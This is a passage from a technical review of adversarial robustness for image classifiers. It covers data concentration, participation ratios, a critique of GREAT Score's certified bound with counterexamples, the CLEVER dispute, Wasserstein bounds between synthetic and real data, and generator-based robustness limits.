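In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) use this observation to give a general reply to impossibility results such as the one for spheres. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. This differs from "concentration of measure", the effect behind the sphere theorem, in which slightly expanding a moderately large set makes it cover almost the whole space.

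They first prove that robustness requires concentrated data. Suppose that the data fit into a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that a classifier has an error rate of at most δ when an adversary can move every input by ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with a volume of at most

C·e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Inputs that are safe from attack must lie at least ε inside this region, and in high dimensions trimming a thin layer off a region removes almost all of its volume. If a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions loses a layer 0.01 thick, only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume remains.

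Concentration alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns each class its own set and everything within ε of it, after removing the overlaps.

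The concentric spheres meet this condition. They have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for every ε below 0.15. This is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, which concerns classifiers that make some errors. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but do not show that training will find it.

They also give an example on a single sphere. The points in class 1 have distances from a fixed point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. An earlier theorem guarantees nearby errors on a sphere only if no class is too dense anywhere. Class 1 is infinitely dense at the fixed point, so the theorem does not apply. If the classifier uses the edge of class 1 as its boundary, an attack of size 0.01 can push the outermost 10% of class 1 across it but, in high dimensions, almost none of class 2.

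In a third example, each class fills a thin slab around a different flat subspace. If the slabs' thickness is negligible, the robust error is at most 2ε, regardless of the number of dimensions.

For data near such subspaces, Pal and colleagues built a classifier with provable guarantees and tested it on MNIST, with images scaled to length 1. They compared it with randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Under attacks of size 0.4, the smoothed network's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, while the new classifier could still recover the true digit. However, the comparison is biased towards the new classifier, because Pal and colleagues confined the attacks to the region where its answer provably stays the same.

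### The dimension of what a network recognises

All of this work concerns the dimension of the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure instead the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They start from random noise, change it step by step until the network is confident that it sees a cat, for example, and repeat this many times. From the covariance matrix C of the resulting images they calculate the participation ratio,

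(Tr C)² / Tr(C²),

which is 1 if the images vary in one direction only and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions. For photographs of one CIFAR-10 class it is about 10. For the images that an undefended network classified confidently, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

Gaussian benchmarks can have a far higher participation ratio than photographs. Salvatore and colleagues find a ratio of about 20 for 224-by-224-pixel photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms. For one class of SynBench images with identity covariance, the ratio is 150,528, the highest possible value.

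Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios. Even the most robust had ratios of about 250, far above that of the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become robust until the set of inputs it assigns to a class has about as few dimensions as the natural images of that class. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

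A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas the standard CIFAR-10 attack has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7, so the model doesn't explain why attacks of the usual size succeed. The correlation across the 18 networks may also be partly a product of the sampling method. The search starts from noise that varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the final images are still mostly the original noise and have nearly its full participation ratio. A low ratio may therefore only mean that the search had to change the noise more, which we would expect with a robust network anyway.

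## Replacing the known model with a learned generator

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) takes its test images from generators that other researchers had trained on real photographs. It estimates a classifier's average input-space margin from the classifier's confidence on these images, without running an attack. The images look far more natural than SynBench's noise, but the best achievable accuracy and robustness on them are unknown.

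### From a generated picture to a score

The generator can be a GAN (generative adversarial network), which learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, or a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Either way, it turns a list z of independent standard normal numbers into a picture G(z). A conditional generator also takes a class as input, so the tester can choose a class, such as cat, and use it as the picture's true class.

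The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class. If f_c is its output for the true class and f_k the highest of its other outputs, the picture's score is

g = √(π/2) · max(f_c − f_k, 0).

The constant √(π/2) is about 1.253, so outputs of 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 0.63. A misclassified picture scores zero. GREAT Score is the average of g over the generated pictures, and the main experiments used 500 of them. It is meant to be a lower bound on the average ℓ2 margin, with misclassified pictures counted as having no margin.

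Li and colleagues also give a sampling bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n pictures is within ε of the average over everything the generator could produce, provided that

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε².

For 500 pictures and 95% confidence, ε is 0.80, or 1.00 after including the constant √(π/2), which the proof leaves out. A bound that large guarantees almost nothing, because the score ranges from 0 to 1.25. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives 0.076 for the same sample, so 500 pictures are enough to separate models whose scores are far apart. Neither bound covers the difference between generated pictures and photographs.

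### Realism without a known optimum

The main experiments use StyleGAN2 for CIFAR-10 and BigGAN for ImageNet. A tester can generate as many new images as needed without handling private photographs.

A GAN, unlike the flows of Theisen and colleagues, provides no density for its pictures, so nobody can calculate the Bayes error. A low score could therefore be due to a poor network or to ambiguous pictures. The labels are also less certain than in a Gaussian benchmark, because a conditional GAN may produce something closer to a dog when the tester asks for a cat.

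### Testing the certificate

Li and colleagues replace the optimum with a theorem that GREAT Score is a certified lower bound on the average margin over the generator's pictures. They also claim that g is a certified radius for each picture, which would mean that no perturbation shorter than g can change the decision. The theorem assumes only that z is standard normal and that the pixel values and the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1.

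A one-pixel example satisfies these assumptions and contradicts the theorem. Suppose that the generator outputs 0.49 for class A and 0.51 for class B, and that the classifier gives class B the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))).

The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995 on both inputs, so GREAT Score is 1.25. But a change of just over 0.01 moves either input across 0.5 and flips the decision, so the true margin is 0.01, about 125 times smaller than the supposed lower bound.

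The proof starts from a correct result that Li and colleagues take from earlier work. The margin is at least (f_c − f_k)/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap f_c − f_k near the picture. In the example L is 500, so this bound is 0.002, safely below the true margin. The proof then continues by "ignoring the local Lipschitz constant" and tries to replace it with a lemma about Gaussian smoothing.

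That lemma, which follows from a result known as Stein's lemma, concerns any function h with values between 0 and 1, however steep. Averaging h over standard normal noise gives a smoother function,

H(u) = E[h(u + z)],

which changes by at most √(2/π) per unit of distance. Li and colleagues take h(z) to be the gap on the picture G(z), or zero if the classifier is wrong, so H(0) is the average gap. It follows correctly that shifting every z by the same vector u can't reduce the average gap to zero if u is shorter than √(π/2) · H(0).

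The next line of the proof shifts the pictures instead, replacing G(z + u) with G(z) + δ. The lemma doesn't cover this step, because the Gaussian noise enters the generator and is never added to the picture. In the one-pixel example, the resulting inequality implies that subtracting 0.011 from every input leaves an average gap of at least 0.99. The actual average is 0.5, because the classifier now gets every class B input wrong. In the preprint, Li and colleagues wrote the average gap as though the noise were added to the picture. They later corrected that expression but kept the inequality that depends on it.

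A second error would remain even if the inequality were true. The inequality applies one shift to all pictures and bounds the average gap, whereas an attacker picks a different perturbation for each picture. For example, a classifier could be confidently right except in extremely thin bands spaced 0.01 apart along one coordinate of z. The average gap would be close to 1, yet every z would lie within about 0.005 of an error. The score therefore doesn't certify robustness even to changes in z.

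The formula would be valid for a classifier whose gap never changes by more than 0.80 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Randomized smoothing could enforce this by averaging the classifier's outputs over copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to every pixel. Since pixel values range from 0 to 1, that much noise would obscure most pictures. With a more practical standard deviation of 0.25, the certified radius would be a quarter of g. GREAT Score applies the formula to the classifier without this averaging.

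Rescaling a classifier's outputs shows the same problem without a specially constructed example. Suppose a two-class network's raw scores differ by 2 before softmax converts them into probabilities. The gap between the probabilities is then 0.76, and g is 0.95. Multiplying all raw scores by 5 raises g to 1.25, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.12. Neither change affects the classifier's decisions, so the margins stay the same.

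### Why the experiments did not expose the error

Li and colleagues checked the certificate against the CW attack. On 20 generated images, g was smaller than the perturbation the attack found, and the average score was below the average CW perturbation for all 17 CIFAR-10 models they tested. But an attack only gives an upper bound on the margin, so a value below that bound can still be larger than the margin.

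The choice of models made a failure even less likely. The comparison included only models with non-zero robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and each resisted AutoAttack on at least 66% of real test images. Their margins are large enough that a score capped at 1.25 will often be smaller than the margin.

Ordinary networks would be a harder test. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a CW attack on a small CIFAR network that was 72.6% accurate. The attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.101 to make the network choose its second most likely class. If the pixel scale is the same, GREAT Score could be a valid lower bound for this network only if the average gap were below about 0.08, which would be very low for a network with that accuracy.

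### The earlier dispute over CLEVER

Estimating L is the hard part of any such certificate. CLEVER, an earlier score that Pin-Yu Chen also helped develop, estimates it by measuring the gradient at random points around a picture and extrapolating to the steepest gradient. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

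His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of about 255 levels before the network processes it. The output is then flat almost everywhere and jumps between levels, so the gradient at random points is zero. CLEVER would treat the network as constant and therefore perfectly robust, though the rounding has barely changed the network.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for testers who can inspect the network and can therefore calculate gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, again measuring the change needed to reach the second most likely class. Rounding each colour channel to eight levels lowered the average CLEVER score from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding did not create a false impression of robustness. The CW attack needed a change of 0.206.

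That answer is good when the tester knows about the rounding, but it doesn't address Goodfellow's other complaint, that CLEVER gives no warning when gradients vanish for a reason the tester hasn't noticed.

GREAT Score fails in much simpler cases because it has no estimate of L. The classifier in the one-pixel example is smooth, so if CLEVER sampled points on both sides of the boundary, it would find the steep section and return a bound close to 0.002.

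### Ranking 17 CIFAR-10 models

A score can be useful for ranking models without being a valid bound. Li and colleagues compared GREAT Score with the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench. The table lists nine of the 17 models. The tuned scores come from a further step described below. The last column gives the average perturbation the CW attack needed on the generated pictures.

| Model | RobustBench robust accuracy (%) | GREAT Score | Tuned GREAT Score | CW perturbation |
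|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.32 | 0.507 | 1.216 | 1.859 |
| Gowal_extra | 80.53 | 0.534 | 1.213 | 1.324 |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | 80.42 | 0.451 | 1.208 | 1.943 |
| Sehwag | 77.24 | 0.227 | 1.143 | 1.392 |
| Augustin_WRN | 76.25 | 0.583 | 1.206 | 1.332 |
| Gowal | 74.50 | 0.124 | 1.116 | 1.253 |
| Augustin2020Adversarial | 72.91 | 0.569 | 1.199 | 1.285 |
| Rony2019Decoupling | 66.44 | 0.275 | 1.101 | 1.165 |
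| Ding2020MMA | 66.09 | 0.112 | 0.909 | 1.095 |

The reported rank correlation between GREAT Score and RobustBench is 0.66. Recalculating it from the published scores for all 17 models gives 0.62. A different set of scores, which Li and colleagues computed on 500 real CIFAR-10 test images, gives 0.66, so they may have used the wrong column.

A more direct test compares the score with the size of the perturbations needed on the same generated pictures, the quantity it is meant to bound. The rank correlation, again recalculated from the published figures, is only 0.38. Li and colleagues report a similar correlation, 0.37, between the score and robust accuracy under AutoAttack on those pictures.

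For example, the Gowal model trained with extra data has more than four times the GREAT Score of the other Gowal model, but the CW attack needed only 6% larger perturbations to fool it. Augustin_WRN has the highest score of the 17 models but was slightly easier to attack than Sehwag, whose score is less than half as high.

The score apparently reflects how confident each training method makes a model. Ngnawé and colleagues found that score gaps can order pictures by margin, but they compared pictures within one robustly trained model. Different models don't share a confidence scale, so the same gap can correspond to quite different margins.

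### Tuning the score against an attack

Li and colleagues improve the ranking by tuning a temperature, a number that divides a model's outputs before the last function turns them into probabilities. They run the CW attack against every model on every generated picture, then choose the temperature at which the GREAT Score ranking best matches the ranking by CW perturbation. This raises the rank correlation with RobustBench to 0.90.

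The better result depends on attacking all 17 models, which weakens the claim that the method needs no attack. The search also tries about 200,000 temperatures between 0 and 2 and evaluates the best one on the same models. Someone could in principle tune the temperature once and apply it to new models without attacking them, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

They also tried four ways of turning raw scores into probabilities. Three of them use the sigmoid function, which converts each class's raw score separately, so the results need not add up to 1.

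| Output function | Best rank correlation with RobustBench |
|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax | 0.90 |

All four satisfy the theorem's conditions, yet two tend to rank the models in reverse. Li and colleagues chose the fourth because it gave the best result, and the results they list for this choice are correlations with RobustBench and AutoAttack. If they based the choice on those correlations, the 0.90 isn't an independent test.

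Part of the improvement may come from ordinary accuracy. Nine of the 17 tuned scores lie between 1.199 and 1.216, close to the maximum of 1.253. With "sigmoid, then softmax", lowering the temperature pushes the gap towards 1 on every correctly classified picture, so the score approaches 1.253 times the model's accuracy on the generated pictures. Ranking the models by that accuracy alone, which Li and colleagues don't report, would be a useful control.

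### Five ImageNet models

For ImageNet, the text gives a rank correlation of 0.8 between GREAT Score and RobustBench, but the table caption gives 0.9. The values in the table give 0.8. The 0.9 is probably left over from the preprint, whose caption gives it as the correlation with AutoAttack on generated pictures. The new caption also gives a correlation of 0.872 between AutoAttack and RobustBench. This is impossible, because the rank correlation for five models without ties must be a multiple of 0.1. The values in the table give 0.6.

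Even 0.8 is weak evidence with only five models, because a random ordering would do at least as well about one time in 15. The comparison also mixes two norms. RobustBench had no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ranking. They also switched from sigmoid to softmax, the function that did worst on CIFAR-10, arguing that the score breaks down when sigmoid is applied to 1,000 classes.

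### Computing time

GREAT Score is much faster than AutoAttack because it passes each picture through the classifier only once. On the CIFAR-10 models, it took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds per picture, while AutoAttack took between 3.6 and 61 seconds. For Rebuffi_extra, 500 pictures took about 19 seconds with GREAT Score and eight and a half hours with AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues report a speed-up of 800 to 2,000 times, but their timings for individual models give 450 to 1,800. These figures exclude the time needed to run the CW attacks used for tuning and to train the generator, though a tester can avoid the training by using a public generator. Measuring ordinary accuracy also takes one pass per image, so speed alone is no reason to prefer GREAT Score to that simpler measure.

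### Generator quality and label validity

To see how much the generator matters, Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 ranking with several GANs and a diffusion model. Generators with a higher Inception Score gave rankings closer to RobustBench's. The Inception Score is high when a standard image classifier assigns each picture to one class with high confidence and the pictures cover many classes. The trend is plausible, but it is based on only about six generators.

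The Inception Score doesn't measure whether a picture belongs to the class the tester requested. If 5% of the pictures have the wrong label, a classifier that identifies every picture correctly with full confidence scores 1.19 instead of 1.25. This loss matters mainly because it could differ between models. A model that had learned the generator's mistakes could score higher than one that recognised what the pictures actually contained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some pictures may be ambiguous and treat the problem as outside the scope of their method.

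They also cite proofs that some GANs converge to the true data distribution under certain conditions, but those proofs do not guarantee that a particular trained StyleGAN2 model has done so.

There is some evidence that models trained on generated pictures have an advantage when the test pictures are also generated. Under AutoAttack on the StyleGAN2 pictures, the four most robust models were Rebuffi_70_ddpm, Rebuffi_28_ddpm, Sehwag and Sehwag_R18. All four come from work that used generative models to supply extra training data. On RobustBench's real pictures they rank third, fourth, sixth and eleventh. Generated pictures may share features that make them easier for these models. The models had not simply memorised StyleGAN2's mistakes, because their training data came from other generators.

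### Auditing face-recognition services

GREAT Score needs only a model's output probabilities, so outsiders can calculate it for a commercial service. Li and colleagues tested six services that classify faces as male or female. They used InterFaceGAN, which can control attributes such as age and eyeglasses, to generate 500 faces for each of four groups.

| Service | Old | Young | With eyeglasses | Without eyeglasses |
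|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaFace | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| Inferdo | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.669 |
| ARSA-Technology | 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 1.082 |
| DeepFace | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Baidu | 1.097 | 1.029 | 0.931 | 1.134 |
| Luxand | 1.091 | 0.912 | 0.673 | 1.010 |

All six services score lower on faces with eyeglasses. Li and colleagues suggest that the services rely on eyeglasses as a misleading cue for gender. But the gender labels came from another classifier, which may make more mistakes on these faces, and the generator may produce worse images of faces with eyeglasses. Comparisons between services are even less reliable, because a provider could raise its score just by reporting more extreme probabilities.

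As a check, Li and colleagues ran Square Attack, which needs only a model's outputs, against DeepFace, with 100 queries per picture and a budget of 2. Accuracy under attack was 84.4% for old faces and 72.6% for young ones. It was 65.8% for faces with eyeglasses and 89.0% for those without. Both differences are in the same direction as the scores. But they don't report accuracy before the attack, so the differences may have already existed.

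The approach has since spread to other kinds of model. Li and colleagues developed GRE Score for chatbots, and *Retention Score* applies the approach to jailbreaks of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. *Retention Score* reports that the security settings of Google's Gemini significantly affect its score, and that GPT-4V is about as robust as Gemini on medium settings.

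## What robustness on synthetic data implies for real data

If synthetic images lie close enough to real ones, a classifier's average margin must be similar on both. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021 preprint, later at ICLR 2022), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a bound of this kind that holds for every classifier. The average counts a misclassified input as having a margin of zero.

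### From one input to an average

Fix a class y, and let r(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest point that the classifier does not assign to y. If x moves to x′, one way to reach an error from x is to go to x′ first and then on to the error nearest to x′. Hence r(x) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + r(x′). The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

This step holds for any classifier, even one whose outputs change abruptly. It requires x and x′ to have the same label, because otherwise r(x) and r(x′) would be distances to different sets of errors.

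Now pair every real image with a synthetic image of the same class. The two average margins can differ by no more than the average distance between partners. Since this is true of any pairing, we can choose the one with the shortest average distance. That shortest average is the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic images of the class, and averaging it over the classes gives the class-conditional Wasserstein distance W. The theorem is then

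|average margin on real data − average margin on synthetic data| ≤ W,

provided that each class is equally common in both datasets.

Suppose that real readings from class B follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, that synthetic ones follow the same curve centred on 1.3, and that class A mirrors class B around zero. The best pairing of real and synthetic readings shifts each one by 0.3, so W = 0.3. For a classifier that cuts at zero, the average margin is 1.08 on the real data and 1.35 on the synthetic data, a difference of 0.26.

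The labels matter as much as the positions. If the synthetic data were the real data with the two labels swapped, the pooled readings would match perfectly, but W would be 2 and the average margin would drop from 1.08 to 0.08.

Sehwag and colleagues also show that no smaller bound holds for every pair of datasets. Moving each real example part of the way towards its nearest error produces a synthetic dataset whose average margin is exactly W smaller.

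The same pairing also gives a bound on robust accuracy, which most benchmarks report instead of average margins. At most a fraction W/t of the pairs are more than t apart, so robust accuracy on real data at strength ε is at least the synthetic robust accuracy at strength ε + t, minus W/t. For example, with W = 0.1 and t = 0.5, 80% robust accuracy on synthetic data at strength 1 guarantees at least 60% on real data at strength 0.5.

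Ordinary accuracy has no such guarantee. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* proves that a classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on real data, even when the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is arbitrarily small. In its experiment, a deliberately mistrained classifier had an error rate of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on their real ImageNet counterparts. This is consistent with the margin bound, which implies that if W is tiny, such a classifier must have a tiny average margin on the synthetic data. A tester who measured margins could therefore detect the problem. Bounds on ordinary loss need an extra assumption to exclude such classifiers. For instance, *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) bounds the effect of adding generated data by a class-conditional Wasserstein distance, but has to assume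 that small distances imply small differences in loss.

### Measuring how close generated images are

W is very hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues found that generated images were an average distance of 9 to 10 from the nearest real CIFAR-10 image, depending on the generator. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 20 times the usual ℓ2 attack strength of 0.5. But a new photograph would probably be about as far from its nearest neighbour, so the distance mostly reflects how sparsely any sample covers the space of images.

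More data reduces the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source distribution very slowly. For data with k dimensions, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the sample size. With k = 20, which is within the range of estimates for CIFAR-10, halving the distance takes about a million times as many images. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds the gap between training and test performance by this distance, so its bound also shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

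Sehwag and colleagues therefore use a substitute called ARC. They train a network to distinguish real from generated pictures while an adversary perturbs both by up to ε. Its accuracy falls towards 50% as ε grows, and it falls sooner if the two kinds of picture are close together. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and 50%:

ARC = ∫ (best robust accuracy at ε − ½) dε.

Without the perturbations, the test could hardly separate good generators from bad ones, because a ResNet-18 identified the generated pictures with at least 98.3% accuracy for every generator.

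ARC was checked by training a ResNet-18 adversarially on a million images from each of seven generators and measuring its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. DDPM is a diffusion model, and the other six generators are GANs. The last column shows whether the labels came from the generator or from a separate classifier.

| Generator | Robust accuracy on real pictures (%) | ARC | FID | Source of labels |
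|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1 | 0.06 | 3.17 | Classifier |
| StyleGAN | 45.0 | 0.32 | 2.92 | Generator |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5 | 1.09 | 12.96 | Classifier |
| E2GAN | 39.6 | 1.19 | 11.26 | Classifier |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7 | 1.30 | 4.30 | Generator |
| NDA | 33.4 | 1.43 | 12.61 | Generator |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4 | 1.55 | 4.61 | Generator |

ARC puts all seven in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times. The rank correlation for FID is only 0.43. FID is a squared Wasserstein distance, but it compares network features instead of pixels and ignores the classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

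Training on DDPM images gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real images, which gave 48.7%. Adding DDPM images to the real ones raised a larger network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%, whereas adding StyleGAN images lowered it slightly, to 52.5%.

ARC predicts which generator helps training, but it can't certify a benchmark. Sehwag and colleagues prove a lower limit on W, W ≥ 4 · ARC, but a guarantee would need an upper limit. W can be large even when ARC is small, for example when the generator mixes up its labels, because ARC is computed without them. Labels may also explain part of the ranking. The classifier that labelled the pictures from three of the generators was 99.0% accurate on real test pictures, and those generators ranked first, third and fourth.

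### Gaussian noise is too far away

The bound is useless for SynBench because its synthetic images are too far from any valid image. Each consists of 150,528 numbers, each with a variance of 1. If the network takes pixel values between −1 and 1, a common convention for vision transformers, about a third of the noise values fall outside that range. Clipping them moves the image by about 151 in ℓ2 distance. The clipped image is the nearest valid image, and it is still noise. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, the minimum distance is about 294. The typical distance to any particular photograph is at least √150,528, or about 388.

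W is therefore at least 151, more than 700 times the attack strength of 0.2 that Ko and colleagues used for robust probing. If the average margin on the noise were 0.2, the average margin on photographs could be anywhere from 0 to at least 151. Correlating neighbouring pixels does not lower the minimum distance, which depends only on how much each pixel varies on its own.

A smaller W would not be enough either, because the theorem compares one classifier on two datasets with the same classes. SynBench fits a linear classifier to separate slightly brighter static from slightly darker static, but a user later fits a different one to separate, say, cats from dogs, and the two share only the frozen network.

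The theorem is more promising for images from a learned generator, such as those used in GREAT Score, because they are much closer to photographs and the tester can use the same classifier on both. But the tester would need an upper bound on W well below the margins, and the sampling problem makes that hard to get.

### When a ranking carries over

A benchmark can rank networks correctly even if its absolute scores are far off. The theorem guarantees that two classifiers keep their order on real data only if their average margins on the synthetic data differ by more than 2W, since in the worst case one margin falls by W and the other rises by W.

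Below that threshold, the ranking of two classifiers can reverse between synthetic and real data. Suppose all real examples of class B are at 1 and all synthetic ones are at 1.3, so W = 0.3. One classifier assigns every reading above 0.5 to B, and another assigns only readings between 0 and 1.6 to B. On the synthetic data their margins are 0.8 and 0.3, so the first looks much better. On the real data their margins are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second is slightly better.

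When W is large, the ranking stays the same only if moving from synthetic to real data changes the margins of all the networks by similar amounts, or at least by amounts that differ less than their scores do. This is an assumption about the networks, so measuring the data alone cannot establish it. It is plausible for networks with similar designs and training, but less so when comparing convolutional networks with transformers, or ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones.

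Only correlations can support the assumption that robustness on synthetic data predicts robustness on real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* found that synthetic and real error rates were positively correlated across a diverse set of ordinarily trained networks, despite its worst-case theorem. That result concerns accuracy on generated counterparts of real photographs, so it gives little support to a robustness ranking based on images of static. SynBench's own correlations for such rankings are weak. Tuning a network to score well on the benchmark would also undermine the assumption, because the network could improve on the synthetic data without changing on real data.

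### Limits that follow from a smooth generator

Generators can also put an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generator g is smooth and that its input z consists of d standard normal numbers. In the simplest version of the smoothness assumption, g stretches distances by at most a factor L.

The argument uses concentration of measure, as the theorem for spheres does:

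1. Take all the lists z whose pictures the classifier does not assign to class i. Write their total probability as Φ(aᵢ).
2. Expand this set by a distance t in every direction. For Gaussian data, the expanded set has a probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + t).
3. Every z that the expansion adds belongs to class i but is within t of a z that the classifier puts in another class. Since g stretches distances by at most L, the two pictures are at most Lt apart.

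Adding up the classes, the share of pictures whose decision changes under some perturbation of length η or less is at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)].

A perturbation of length L is enough for at least 68% of the pictures with two equally common classes, and for at least 89% with ten classes. These shares do not depend on d, but the typical length of z is about √d. If pictures are about as long as their z and L is close to 1, a perturbation of length L is about 10% of a picture's length for d = 100 and 1% for d = 10,000.

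The limit covers any change of decision, including a correct one, so it applies to people as well as networks. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations don't fool people, no very smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural images.

They also allow for an imperfect generator. If the Wasserstein distance between generated and real pictures is δ, the average distance from a real picture to a change in the classifier's decision is at most 0.80L + δ for two balanced classes and 0.47L + δ for ten. The δ comes from the same pairing argument as before, but the pairs need not share a label because only the classifier's decision matters.

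Fawzi and colleagues used a DCGAN, an early type of GAN, with d = 100 in their experiments. The table gives the perturbation length, as a percentage of a picture's typical length, that is enough to change the decision on a quarter of the pictures.

| Dataset and network | Upper limit (%) | On-manifold (%) | Any perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 36 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
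| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 10 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet, adversarially trained | 10 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Even the adversarially trained network is 50 times below the limit, and the ordinary one is 500 times below, but a classifier 50 times as robust may not exist. When Fawzi and colleagues measured perturbations of z instead of the image, which removes L from the calculation, the SVHN networks were within a factor of three of the limit. Much of the gap therefore comes from the conversion to image distances, which assumes that the generator stretches every direction as much as the one it stretches most.

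They also show that off-manifold weakness is partly avoidable. One can modify any classifier to replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce before classifying it. The modified classifier's margin against arbitrary perturbations is at least half the original's on-manifold margin.

### A separate generator for each class

A single smooth generator has to pass continuously from one class to another, so it must either stretch distances a great deal or place the classes close together. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each class its own generator. For MNIST, they estimated L at 27 for a single generator, and at that value Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives no usable limit for perturbations below 3. With separate generators, the estimates for the digits 0 to 4 were between 7.8 and 10.3.

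When each class has its own generator, the classes may be far apart, so the limit on robust accuracy applies only to classifiers that already make some errors. Zhang and colleagues assumed an error rate of at least 1.5% for generated MNIST digits and 15% for generated pictures of ten ImageNet classes, to match the most accurate robust networks they had trained. They then compared the limit with the best accuracy any trained network achieved under PGD attack.

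| Generated data | ℓ2 budget | Upper limit (%) | Best trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.8 | 83.5 |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 2 | 81.8 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3 | 80.0 | 27.8 |

The assumed error rate mostly determines the ImageNet limit. The limit would be 85% with no adversary, and an adversary with a budget of 3 lowers it by only five points. The published figures imply an L of about 15. L would have to be about 1.8 to bring the limit down to the 27.8% that the best network achieved, which would require a generator roughly eight times smoother.

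Zhang and colleagues used on-manifold attacks to try to raise the lower end of this range. If a classifier reaches some robust accuracy on the manifold, the same accuracy is achievable against all perturbations in principle, because one could correct the classifier's answers everywhere off the manifold and leave its on-manifold errors unchanged. The trained networks resisted on-manifold attacks far better than ordinary attacks, and on the ImageNet pictures their on-manifold robust accuracy came fairly close to the limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current networks are far less robust than the data allow. However, their on-manifold attack searches through the generator and can get stuck, so some of the apparent resistance may be due to failed attacks.

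## Attacks on real data as the standard of comparison

Researchers usually judge a synthetic robustness score by how well it agrees with robust accuracy on photographs. For a frozen network, that accuracy depends on what the attack targets, the attack's norm and strength, and the dataset.

### Two attacks on a frozen network

A head attack goes through a trained linear classifier, the "head". It looks for the change δ to the picture that maximises the classifier's loss,

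loss( head(f(x + δ)), y ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is the frozen network. An embedding attack needs neither a head nor labels. It pushes the representation as far as possible from its clean value by maximising

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

under the same limit. The tester can then report the distance, or the accuracy of a linear classifier on the shifted representations.

These attacks can rank networks differently because only movement towards the boundary can change a linear classifier's prediction. Suppose every representation lies 1 unit from the boundary. In network A, an attacker can move the representation by 5 units parallel to the boundary but by only 0.5 towards it. In network B, the attacker can move it by 2 units in any direction. B is more robust when judged by distance, but a head attack fails on every picture in A and succeeds on every picture in B.

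An embedding attack can also leave B's accuracy intact, because it isn't designed to move points towards the boundary. In a representation of 768 numbers, a shift of 2 units in a random direction moves the point only about 0.07 units towards or away from the boundary.

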